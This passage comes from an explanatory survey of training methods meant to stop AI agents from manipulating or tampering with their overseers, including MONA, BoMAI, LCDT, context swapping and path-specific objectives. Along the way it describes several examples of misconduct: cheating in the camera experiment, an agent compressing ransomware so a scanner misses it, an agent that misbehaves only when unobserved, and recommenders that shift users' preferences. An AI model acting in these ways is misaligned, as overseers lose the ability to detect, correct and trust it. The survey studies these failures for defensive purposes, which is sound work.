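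If manipulation is a concern, whether the overseer expects to be pleased with the result is therefore a poor basis for approval, because a manipulated overseer will be pleased. It is safer to ask whether the overseer can see how a step helps with the task. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safest to approve only steps that would help the overseer finish the task personally, but this restricts the agent most. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to estimate an action's usefulness assuming the agent will continue the task, without watching what it does next.

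### A learned overseer in the camera world

The camera experiment took its approval from a policy that already did the task perfectly, which no real project would have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this with approval learned from examples. Two simple classifiers estimated the probabilities that an action belonged to intended behaviour and to cheating, and the approval was the difference between them.

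| Training | Episodes with cheating | Episodes with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and exact approval come from result files that the original team released. Heath reran the simpler tabular version of the experiment but not the full training behind those figures, so the table confirms the original analysis more than it replicates the experiment.

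With learned approval, the agent never cheated but seldom did the task. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole may not be able to block a camera first, and Heath acknowledges that the approval may have been too weak for the agent to learn anything from it. Longer training could bring back either competence or cheating. Heath concludes that the main problem now is to build learned approval with enough foresight to be useful, without rewarding cheating again.

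Another difficulty with this design is that one of the classifiers learns from examples of cheating, so somebody must already know what cheating looks like. MONA was attractive mainly because the overseer didn't need to know this.

### What the method costs and when to use it

MONA will almost always get less of the measured reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't optimise the total reward. Whether it also does worse at the real task depends on how well the reward measures that task. In the coding experiment the reward was a poor measure, and the model trained with MONA wrote better programs than the one trained the ordinary way.

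When the outcome measure is perfect, rewarding by the overseer's forecast instead sacrifices some performance. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, since no overseer would have foreseen its value. Filan, who was less sure because commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it, proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgment to measure how far it could surpass the amateur. Judging a move is easier than inventing it, so the program should improve on its overseer somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues prove a limited version of this: if the approval is the reward an expert would expect to earn after the action, MONA does at least as well as the expert by the measured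 reward.

The paper advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes developers could mostly detect and correct. It recommended better monitoring first, except for safety properties where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and the monitor isn't reliable. In its example of how monitoring could fail, an agent that is supposed to make money discovers ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If developers then train the agent against the scanner in the ordinary way, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code brings no extra reward unless the overseer sees a use for it, even if nobody has thought of compression as a threat.

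Developers also have to choose how much counts as one step. Lindner suggested the longest step in which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or set up something irreversible. For an agent doing research, that might mean judging its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. Even an hour could be too long to prevent manipulation if the agent spends it talking to the overseer, because a whole campaign of persuasion would fit in one step.

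Lindner remarked that ordinary training on human feedback is "kind of MONA already", because developers usually score one response at a time. The method therefore adds most for agents that act over many steps, but there is little evidence from such agents. The team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations but couldn't get the agents of the time to explore sensible strategies. No later experiment seems to have tested MONA on language-model agents doing realistic work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists it among the remedies for deceptive agents but doesn't test it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a very powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's approval, though myopic training gives it much less opportunity to do so.

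### Short horizons and influence on people

Shortening an agent's horizon removes some reasons to influence people. Carroll and colleagues point out that an agent trained with a five-step horizon can't learn a form of influence that takes ten steps. A short horizon can also leave too few steps for influence to increase total reward. In the earlier example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, if the reward for each exposure is Bob's rating at the time, converting him gives −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third. Carroll and colleagues proved more generally that if a change in a person is permanent and the long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to cause it.

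But a system with a short horizon can also fail to account for the later harm from its influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends clickbait. A misleading headline gets more engagement now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. Suppose an honest headline earns a reward of 5 from a trusting user and clickbait earns 8, while a disillusioned user gives 2 and 3. A system that looks one step ahead always picks clickbait, because it earns more from either user. Over ten recommendations it earns 8 + 9 × 3 = 35, when honest headlines would have earned 50. A system with a longer horizon would factor in the later loss and choose honest headlines. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

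MONA can discourage clickbait in a way that a purely myopic system can't, because the overseer can foresee the loss of trust and withhold approval. This works only if the disapproval outweighs the reward for extra engagement and the overseer isn't fooled by the headline. If the overseer is also the reader, the headline may raise approval as well as engagement.

A longer horizon does not always mean more reward and more risk. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent chooses between two paths. The upper path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, in that order, and the lower path gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path, for a total of 91. One that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path, for a total of −91. One that looks three steps ahead takes the upper path again. Similarly, a myopic agent can begin a long manipulation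 by accident if the overseer likes the first step for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues therefore offer no guarantee against multi-step reward hacks, though they think an agent is much less likely to stumble on one than to find one by optimising for it.

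## Keeping the agent ignorant of the overseer or of its effects on the overseer

Counterfactual feedback, decoupled approval and MONA change which rewards shape the agent. Other proposals limit what the agent knows, in the hope that it can't plan to manipulate an overseer it doesn't understand or learn a trick whose results it never sees.

"Ignorance" can mean three things here. A system that recommends news articles might have no model of its readers' minds. It might have a good model of them but be trained without ever seeing how its earlier recommendations changed them. Or it might predict those changes accurately but ignore them when choosing what to recommend.

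### An AI that doesn't model minds

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the behaviorist genie, an AI that may model minds only in ways its designers have approved. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes it as extremely good with material objects and technology but limited in its understanding of people. This restriction is meant partly to prevent the AI from manipulating its programmers.

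The condition is that every model of a mind that the AI uses must belong to an approved class. To enforce it, the designers need a reliable way to tell when the AI is modelling a human, even indirectly, by modelling something that people partly affect, such as traffic, prices or the contents of an inbox. People could instead approve each new subject by hand, but Arbital points out that this would take a lot of vigilance if the AI tried to open a new subject every second.

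Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, considers making an AI that is bad at manipulation even if it wants to manipulate people, just as a brilliant engineer can be socially clueless. Byrnes has some ideas for how this might work but thinks it would be very hard to keep stable, because a competent superintelligence would eventually figure people out.

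An AI without a model of people would also be easier to check. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) imagines an AI that designs a city's transit system and people who inspect its plans. Suppose half of the plans are good and the inspectors pass every good one. If they also pass 10% of the bad plans, a plan that passes is good 91% of the time. If the AI has a model of the inspectors and gets 60% of its bad plans past them, the figure falls to about 63%. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a small design change could turn a system with an accurate model of people into one that uses the model to manipulate them, so a bug could do more harm.

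Some pressure to fool the inspectors remains even when the system has no model of them. If people reject bad plans and rework the system until they like what it produces, they tend to end up with a system whose flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure from a system that optimises against a model of its inspectors.

### The agent in a sealed room

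There is a theorem for a narrower kind of ignorance, in which the agent may know a lot about people but doesn't believe that events outside its room can change its reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps.

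In episode i, the agent maximises the expected value of

Σ r_(i,j), summed over the remaining steps j of that episode,

according to whichever model of the world it currently finds most probable. By the time the operator can do anything outside, all the rewards in this sum are fixed, so the agent gains nothing from power in the outside world.

This argument assumes that the agent has the right model. The rewards the operator types are also stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with that memory, the agent's experience fits two models equally well. In one, its reward is what the operator types, and in the other, it is what the memory holds. An agent that believes the memory model might trick the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the memory. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram of the real situation doesn't guarantee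 good behaviour, because the agent plans with its own model of it.

Their remedy is to make the agent favour models that use little memory while an episode is running. A model with ℓ cells of such memory gets a prior probability proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten extra cells make a model 1,024 times less probable at the start. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen during an episode and updating it afterwards, unless the outside world affects the current rewards in that model.

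Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on the outside effects of the current episode's actions. Their theorem states that, as β approaches 0,

P(from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a benign model) → 1.

The proof has three parts. The agent's most probable model becomes accurate with enough experience. The agent almost certainly stops using models that need more memory than the true one if the penalty is harsh enough. By assumption, every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. The only support for this assumption, apart from intuition, is a survey of successful game-playing agents, which used more memory in larger environments.

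The theorem leaves a large gap in protection against manipulating the overseer, because the operator is in the room with the agent. The agent has no reason to use the operator to gain power outside, but it still has a reason to persuade the operator to give it a high score. Cohen and colleagues accept that an agent asked for a solution will aim for a convincing one, which will be correct only as far as the operator can tell. They consider this failure tolerable because people can discover it and adjust, for example by using the next episode to ask for the best argument against the agent's last proposal.

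The theorem also guarantees nothing about the early episodes. Nobody could run the algorithm, which the paper calls "wildly intractable", because it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives.

### Moving learners between environments

A recommender can have an accurate model of its readers but no experience of changing them. It can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by making readers more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is *hidden* if the learner wouldn't pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training, and *revealed* otherwise.

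Myopic training should hide the incentive to change readers, since the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which the agent cooperates or defects at each step. Cooperating stands for the unwanted behaviour of giving up reward now to cause a change that brings more later. It lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. Always cooperating earns 0 per step and always defecting earns −0.5, but a properly myopic agent should defect, because defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step.

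Simple myopic policy-gradient learners passed the test, but many failed when combined with population-based training, which runs a group of learners side by side and, every few steps, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This selection can favour learners that have improved their own future conditions, even though each learner's updates ignore the future.

Myopic Q-learning failed without any such selection. From a starting point that favoured cooperation, 10 of 30 runs learned to cooperate most of the time. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it mostly saw the reward for cooperating just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. Q-learning with decoupled approval needed a correction for the same kind of confounding.

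As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which runs N learners in N copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, the benefit goes to whichever learner comes next. If N is larger than the number of steps between selections, the next selection happens before any learner can return to a copy it improved.

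In the game, swapping eliminated the Q-learning failures and reduced unwanted cooperation under population-based training to close to the level seen without that training. The main exception was a group of only ten learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

### The recommendation simulation

Krueger and colleagues then built a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, and loyal types are more likely to appear. The recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the click.

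Write g_x for the loyalty of user type x and W_xy for its interest in article type y. After the recommender puts y at the top for a user of type x, the simulation makes two changes:

- g_x increases by 0.03 × W_xy, so users who like what they see come back more often, and the loyalty of users who dislike it falls.
- W_xy increases by 0.003, and the simulation then rescales x's interests. Seeing a topic makes users more interested in it.

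The researchers ran 20 trials of 20 learners each, with and without population-based training that selected for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and shifted the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the service. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, selection was associated with larger changes in users when accuracy was above about 60%, and with smaller changes when it was below that.

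The simulation's rules guarantee that any recommender will change its users. The experiment shows that a different training procedure can increase how much they change while the measure of success stays the same. A company that compares versions of an assistant by how satisfied their users are after a month is running a similar selection process, even if it trains each version myopically.

Context swapping didn't solve the problem here. It had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed when population-based training was used, and it mainly slowed learning when that training wasn't used. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because all copies start with the same users but diverge as different recommenders influence them, so a recommendation that works in one copy may fail in another.

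Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, add that learners eventually return to copies they have already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. They reran the simulation with 100 random seeds and let each recommender make ten recommendations per step. Swapping slowed the drift in users' interests at first because the recommenders learned more slowly. But training on more varied users later made them more accurate, and an accurate recommender shows people the same favourite topics more often. By the end, users' interests had drifted further with swapping than without it, and even random recommendations had caused some drift.

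Swapping therefore works best when the copies stay interchangeable and don't affect one another, and when no learner returns to a copy soon enough to benefit. An assistant with one long-term overseer meets none of these conditions, since nobody can replace the overseer with an uninfluenced copy at every step. Where the method works, it doesn't penalise legitimate persuasion. Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them, and they often prefer the former because good arguments and evidence should be able to change minds.

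### Predicting an effect without counting it

An agent can also keep an accurate model of the overseer but ignore part of that model when deciding what to do. A TI-ignoring agent ignores changes to its own reward function in this way. Taylor (2016) formalised this approach for any one chosen variable in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*.

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* applies it to every other agent. LCDT stands for lonely causal decision theory. When an LCDT agent chooses an action, it assumes that the action can't affect any other agent's decision, or any later decision of its own. Suppose a human gives response h with probability P(h | a) after action a. The agent replaces this with

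P̄(h) = Σ q(a′) P(h | a′), summed over its possible actions a′,

where q is a fixed guess about what the agent itself will do. P̄(h) is the same whichever action the agent considers.

Suppose an overseer approves a plan 90% of the time after a misleading pitch and 50% of the time after a plain description. If q gives each an equal chance, the agent expects approval 70% of the time whichever it uses, so it has no reason to mislead. It also has no reason to explain anything truthfully, or even to ask someone to open a door. The post suggests using such agents to simulate human reasoning instead.

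Ignoring the overseer's reactions can make an agent's bad behaviour easier to catch. In one of the post's test problems, an agent can't tell whether it is in training, where an overseer is watching, or in deployment. Misbehaving in training earns 1 and ends the run. Behaving well in training takes the agent to deployment, where misbehaving earns 4. If training and deployment each last one step, an agent that always misbehaves earns 1, while one that misbehaves with probability 5/8 at each step averages about 1.56, because it sometimes gets past the overseer. An LCDT agent ignores its effect on the overseer, so it always misbehaves, and the overseer finds out during training.

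The guarantee depends on the agent's model labelling people as agents. If the model represents a person as a mechanism with many parts, none of which counts as an agent, nothing stops the agent from manipulating that person. Byrnes expects that as AI systems become more capable, they will increasingly model people this way, as systems that respond predictably to interventions.

### Whether a useful assistant can lack a model of its user

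Some work requires little knowledge of people. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of proving theorems, and suggest that in some cases an independent algorithm could replace human feedback. Even designing a transit system is harder to do without knowledge of people, because the designer needs to know how they travel.

An assistant that explains things needs to know even more about its user. Byrnes argues that an AI can't explain a new and unintuitive idea without caring whether the listener ends up understanding it. It has to notice where the listener is confused and look for a better explanation. The same knowledge would help it find a misleading explanation that convinces the listener, so removing that knowledge would prevent legitimate persuasion along with manipulation. A comment under Arbital's entry says it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for safety.

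Each rating also gives the agent evidence of what the overseer likes and what the overseer fails to notice, so an agent that starts out ignorant of its overseer becomes less ignorant as training continues.

### Whether ignorance lasts, and how to check it

Developers can keep some kinds of knowledge out of a language model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training set. On unrelated subjects, the models performed as well as models trained on unfiltered data.

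The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as models withstood when their safeguards were added after the initial training. This is good evidence that ignorance can survive some retraining, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used in the original training.

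The result is hard to extend to knowledge of people. A blocklist can pick out virology because most documents never mention it, but almost everything people write reveals something about how people think. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training in computer-generated virtual worlds instead, which would rule out most of the text that makes language models useful. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it in the prompt, and a conversation with an overseer supplies knowledge of that overseer in the same way.

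Checking for ignorance is difficult too. Context swapping passed the simple tests designed for it and then failed in the recommendation simulation, so success in a small environment may not carry over to a larger one. Asking a model questions about people has another weakness, because a model that recognises the test could hide what it knows. (It would need some understanding of its testers to do so.)

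Retraining is a stronger check. A few hundred steps of further training often restore an ability that a model has only learned to withhold, whereas a model that never had the ability should need much more. To apply this check to manipulation, researchers would need to measure a model's ability to mislead people separately from its ability to explain things to them.

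## Removing the reward that flows through changes in the overseer

An agent can know its overseer well and still have no reason to change them, provided the change brings it no reward. Path-specific objectives are meant to achieve this by scoring each action as if the overseer's beliefs had developed the way they would have after some default action. They exclude only the effects that pass through a part of the world the designers have picked, whereas an LCDT agent ignores its effects on every other agent, which leaves little it can usefully do. Farquhar and colleagues set out the method in 2022, three years before MONA, in the paper where they also reran the news simulation with context swapping.

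### Delicate state

The method divides the world into ordinary state, S, and delicate state, Z. A part of the world is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, because few designers would want to specify which beliefs an assistant's users should hold, and an assistant with a motive to shift those beliefs could do a lot of damage. The price of an asset can be delicate because the law may forbid deliberately moving it. The program that computes the agent's reward can also be delicate, because once the agent has altered it, the program may no longer penalise the alteration.

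Leaving the delicate state out of the reward function doesn't protect it. A recommender rewarded only for clicks still gains by changing opinions.

### Scoring an action

The designers choose a default action, ā, and assume some policy π for the agent's later steps. Scoring a candidate action a then takes three calculations:

1. Predict how the delicate state would develop if the agent took ā. Call the result Z_ā.
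2. Predict how the ordinary state would develop if the agent took a, using Z_ā wherever the delicate state makes a difference.
3. Add up the rewards, again using Z_ā for the delicate state.

The agent picks the action that maximises

E[U(a, Z_ā)],

where U is the total reward if the agent follows π afterwards. A standard agent maximises E[U(a, Z_a)], in which the candidate action also determines how the delicate state develops. (The paper also subtracts the reward expected from the default action, which is the same for every candidate and so changes no decision.) The name comes from Judea Pearl's work on path-specific effects, which measure how much of a cause's effect travels along chosen routes. Medical researchers already used them for this before anyone applied them to AI safety.

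Suppose a recommender's political posts agitate its users. Agitated users click on 60% of political posts, while calm users click on 30% of political posts and 40% of apolitical ones. A standard agent shows political posts because they get 0.6 clicks per post instead of 0.4. If mood is the delicate state and an apolitical post is the default, the agent scores both kinds of post as if the user were calm. Political posts then score 0.3 and apolitical ones 0.4, so the agent shows apolitical posts.

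If calm users clicked on five political posts in ten, the same agent would show political posts and agitate its users anyway. The agitation would be a side effect of showing people what they already wanted to read.

### What happens to the diagram

In a diagram with many steps, the next delicate state has arrows from the agent's action, the ordinary state and the present delicate state. From the current step onwards, the model used for scoring keeps only the arrow from the present delicate state. Deleting only the arrow from the action wouldn't be enough, because a recommender could still change opinions indirectly, for example by first changing whom the user follows.

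With both arrows gone, no directed path leads from the action to the delicate state, so the path test rules out an instrumental control incentive on that state. The arrows leading out of the delicate state remain, so the agent can still respond to what people believe.

Deleting arrows from the causal diagram doesn't change the real world, where the agent's actions affect people's beliefs as much as before. The proof rules out only a motive to influence the delicate state, and Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent trained this way may still influence it systematically while pursuing something else.

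### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way earns 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking the path, and taking it achieves nothing until they move. The agent can also push the person into the river, which earns 0 and clears the path.

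A standard agent barges the person aside and takes the short way, for a total of 10. If we instead treat the person's position as the delicate state and score every plan as if the person stayed in place, barging no longer helps. In the scoring model, the person is still on the path afterwards and the short way earns 0, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1.

If the person has already fallen into the river for some other reason, the present position is "river", so the short way scores 10 and the agent takes it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that acts at random one time in ten. It occasionally barges by accident, and then uses the cleared path. They scored the agents with an extra penalty of 11 for barging, which was not applied in training. The standard agent scored −1, the path-specific agent without random actions scored 1, and the one with random actions scored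 0.9.

A designer could simply have put that penalty into the reward, and Farquhar and colleagues agree that this would work here. It works because it is clear what to penalise, whereas with a change in someone's political beliefs it is not.

The agent's willingness to use a path that happens to be clear is less desirable when the delicate state is an overseer's beliefs. Suppose an assistant's careless summary leaves the overseer thinking that a safety test has passed. At the next step, the assistant scores its plans with that mistaken belief as the present value. Although the assistant had no motive to mislead the overseer, plans that benefit from the mistake now get full credit, and it has no motive to correct the mistake because doing so earns nothing.

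### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Usually the agent doesn't take the default action, so designers have to estimate how the delicate state would have developed if it had. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this.

The most principled option is to choose a trustworthy baseline policy and predict how the delicate state would develop under it. This requires a simulation good enough to also predict how everything else would have gone. If designers can't build one, they can assume a rule for how the delicate state drifts by itself, for example that people grow slightly fonder of their favourite topic every week. The crudest option is to freeze the delicate state at its present value, as in the ice-cream example, which works if designers can record that value and expect it to change little.

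Whichever they choose, the estimate must not depend on the action under consideration, even indirectly. If designers estimated a user's natural opinions from a survey taken after the user read the agent's message, the message could change the survey answers, and the agent would again have a motive to manipulate the user.

The formula is hard to apply when the overseer rates written answers. It requires the rating the overseer would give if the answer had not changed their beliefs, but nobody can rate an answer without reading it. Designers would have to predict that rating with a model of the overseer, and ratings given after reading would be poor data for fitting that model.

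### Why experiments are not enough

Over a single step, designers can estimate the parts of the calculation separately, by measuring what people believe after the default action and how much reward each action earns from people with given beliefs. Over several steps, this approach generally fails, however many experiments they run. Farquhar and colleagues derive this result from a 2005 theorem by Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl.

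The ordinary state just after the first action causes the difficulty. Its direct effect on later rewards counts towards the score, so the calculation needs the value the state takes under a. But its effect on later beliefs is supposed to follow the default, so the calculation also needs the value under ā. No experiment can show both values for the same person on the same occasion.

Suppose a news service can show a reader an investigation or, by default, a weather report. Half of all readers would open the investigation if shown it, and half would open the weather report if shown that instead. Opening either article makes a reader keen on news that evening. The reward is a click on a follow-up story, and readers click if they opened the article they were shown and are keen.

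The path-specific score of the investigation is the share of readers who would open it *and* would have become keen if they had seen the weather report instead, which is the share who would open both. The score is 0.5 if the same half of the readership opens both articles, and 0 if one half opens investigations and the other half opens weather reports. Every experiment gives the same results in both cases.

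A simulator can measure how many simulated readers would open both articles by running each reader twice with the same random numbers, once for each article. But the result depends on how the designers wrote the simulator. If they made the two choices independent, the score would be 0.25, and no trial on real readers could show whether that was right.

A wrong estimate doesn't restore the agent's incentive to manipulate the overseer, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the candidate action. The agent may choose worse actions, but under its own scoring model it still can't gain by changing the delicate state. This is an advantage over methods whose guarantee fails when an estimate is wrong, such as direct learning with a faulty likelihood.

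Before any of this applies, designers need a causal diagram of the situation, which means deciding how to divide the world into variables. They also need to observe the delicate state at least partly. Both are hard when the delicate state is a person's beliefs.

### Less drift among simulated readers

Farquhar and colleagues tried the objective in the simulated news service, where selecting the most accurate recommenders makes users' interests change faster. They treated users' interests as delicate state and users' loyalty as ordinary state, because they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service.

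Each recommender still learned to predict clicks in the usual way. The researchers changed only the score used every ten steps to choose which recommenders to copy and which to drop. The new score measured how well each recommender would have done if users' interests had followed their natural course, rather than how well it did with the interests users actually developed. One version froze interests at their starting values. Another simulated how interests would have developed under random recommendations, and a third assumed that each user's interest in their favourite topic grew slightly at every step.

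Across 100 random seeds of 2,000 steps each, all three versions reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts. Random recommendations were the best baseline by a small margin. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary selection, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

These conditions favoured the method because the researchers knew the simulation's rules exactly and the scoring procedure could read each user's interests from a table. A real service would have to infer interests from clicks that its own recommendations had already shaped.

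The users' interests also kept drifting under every version, and even under completely random recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues could not say whether the remaining drift was good or bad for the users, because nobody had specified which interests the users ought to have. Interests were called delicate for this reason.

### When unintended influence does harm

A path-specific objective removes the agent's motive to influence the overseer's beliefs, but the agent can still influence them by accident. The objective is therefore safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *stable* if it meets this condition. They compare it to a program that makes people type out a command in full before it deletes their files, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker.

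They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already live among many conflicting influences. But they add that stability could fail if the content that most interests a person also happens to radicalise them, since a recommender that optimises only for interest will then radicalise them. The news simulation is unstable by construction, because any article makes users more interested in its topic.

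A single bad outcome can show that something is unstable, but there is no general way to prove that it is stable. Anything that can be manipulated is unstable under some behaviour, so the practical question is how likely an agent is to behave that way without trying to.

When an overseer talks to a capable assistant all day, the assumption looks only slightly doubtful to me for casual topics, but seriously doubtful wherever clear, confident prose tends to mislead.

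An assistant can learn to write that way because it helps with the task, and overseers may then trust its weaker arguments as much as its strong ones.

### Good influence loses its reward too

Removing the reward that flows through a user's trust removes the agent's reason to keep that trust, along with any reason to abuse it. In the earlier example of a recommender whose clickbait makes users distrust it, a standard agent that looks ten steps ahead shows honest headlines to keep their trust. If the designers declare trust delicate and hold it fixed in the objective, the agent compares only the immediate rewards, 8 for clickbait and 5 for an honest headline, and picks clickbait at every step.

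Treating trust as ordinary state, as the news experiment treated loyalty, would restore the honest headlines, but it would also reward the agent for winning trust it doesn't deserve. Farquhar and colleagues call deciding what counts as delicate a complicated ethical decision, and here whether the agent behaves well depends on that decision.

The objective treats legitimate persuasion much as LCDT does. It doesn't penalise a true warning, but a warning that is useful only because it changes the overseer's beliefs scores no better than silence. Designers who want an assistant to inform people would have to reward something else directly, such as the accuracy of what it writes.

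### Influence without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues connect stability to an objection that Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised in 2021. The objection is that an agent may systematically influence a protected variable, even without an incentive to do so, if that variable shares information with the agent's reward.

A hypothetical online shop can show customers a film about an expensive bicycle. The film makes them overrate the bicycle and also teaches them how to use its gears. Six in ten customers who see the film buy the bicycle, compared with two in ten who don't. The designers declare customers' opinions delicate and have the agent predict sales as if the film had not changed those opinions.

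In the agent's data, every customer who knows about the gears also overrates the bicycle, so the data don't show whether knowledge or opinion drives sales. If the agent concludes that opinion does, it predicts a sales rate of two in ten with opinions held fixed and has no reason to show the film. If it concludes that knowledge does, it still predicts six in ten and shows the film to everyone, as it would have without the path-specific objective.

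The theorem about incentives still holds for this agent, because its plan doesn't involve opinions, but the customers still end up overrating the bicycle. Data on people who learned about the gears without changing their opinion would help, but such people may be unusual in other ways, and the agent would base its treatment of everyone on them.

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines a broader concept for such cases, the impact incentive, which covers an agent's tendency to influence a variable either as a means to reward or as a side effect. A path-specific objective is designed to remove only the influence that is a means to reward.

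*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) instead tests the policy that training produces, by comparing it with the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations can't affect users' later preferences. If the two policies choose differently in any state, the recommender is exploiting user tampering. This test would catch the bicycle shop if opinions really drive its sales, whatever explanation the agent has learned. But it needs a simulator in which designers can switch off the effect on preferences. If trust counts as a preference, the test would also flag the recommender that avoids clickbait to keep its users' trust, because that recommender would show clickbait in a world where trust never changed.

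### Earlier proposals as choices of what to hold fixed

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier methods can be read as path-specific objectives with different substitutes for the delicate state. In *Agent Incentives*, for example, Everitt and colleagues suggest learning a model of a user's preferences, freezing it, and rewarding the recommender according to the frozen model.

| Method | Delicate state | What the scoring uses instead |
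|---|---|---|
| Current-RF optimisation | Reward function | Its present value |
| Frozen preference model | User's preferences | Their value when the designers froze the model |
| Counterfactual reward function | Reward function | Its value under a baseline policy |
| Decoupled approval | The process that produces approval | Its state after a separate draw from the agent's own policy |
| Context swapping | The environment a learner faces | An environment that other learners have influenced |

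Current-RF optimisation matches the path-specific objective under the assumption that the reward function is private. Charlie breaks that assumption because he drinks more water when he aims for more, so a current-RF agent gains by making him anxious enough to raise his target. A path-specific objective that treats Charlie's target as delicate uses the old target both to score the outcome and to predict how much he drinks. In the scoring model he still drinks one unit, so the agent gains nothing by making him anxious. The path-specific objective is therefore the better choice when the reward function is a person's preferences.

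Decoupled approval fits less well. The query plays the role of the candidate action, and the action the agent carries out plays the role of the default. But Farquhar and colleagues want a trustworthy default, and they warn that standard convergence proofs don't apply if the substitute depends on the agent's current policy. Decoupled approval takes its default from that policy. For example, if an investment assistant often sends its overseer a misleading pitch, the default overseer is one who has often heard the pitch. This dependence seems to have caused the confounding that made decoupled Q-learning tamper until its designers corrected the step size.

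The comparison doesn't include MONA. It cuts every route through later states and rewards, delicate or not, and relies on the overseer's forecast to replace what it cuts.

These methods also share the stability assumption, which Farquhar and colleagues say earlier papers had not acknowledged. A current-RF or counterfactual agent may have no motive to change its overseer, but its guarantee offers little protection if its ordinary work changes the overseer for the worse.

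### Related work since 2025

Nobody seems to have published work that trains a language model with a path-specific objective to protect its overseer's beliefs, apart from earlier work that trained agents against deception. Recent papers use parts of the idea in other ways.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyses an AI adviser mathematically. In each round, a person chooses between a hard task worth 1 to them and an easy one worth nothing. When left alone, they always choose the hard one. People who have come to rely on the adviser approve of the same answer more, so the adviser can gain later by increasing their reliance now. How much it does this depends on its discount factor, the weight it gives to later rewards. Its influence, on a scale from 0 to 1, levels off at 1/3 when the discount factor is 0.6, at 8/9 when it is 0.9, and at about 0.99 when it is 0.99.

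At an influence of 8/9, the person is guaranteed only 1/9 per round, even if the adviser in fact always recommends the hard task. Without the extra approval for reliance, the adviser has no reason to invest in influence, however patient it is. A path-specific objective that treated reliance as delicate should also remove that reason, because it would not count any increase in the bonus caused by the adviser's own actions.

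*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has a language-model agent draw a causal influence diagram of its task, consult it before acting, and revise it as it learns more. The diagram helps the agent reason about the consequences of its actions, and outsiders can check it. The method doesn't change the training reward, so any incentive to manipulate the overseer remains.

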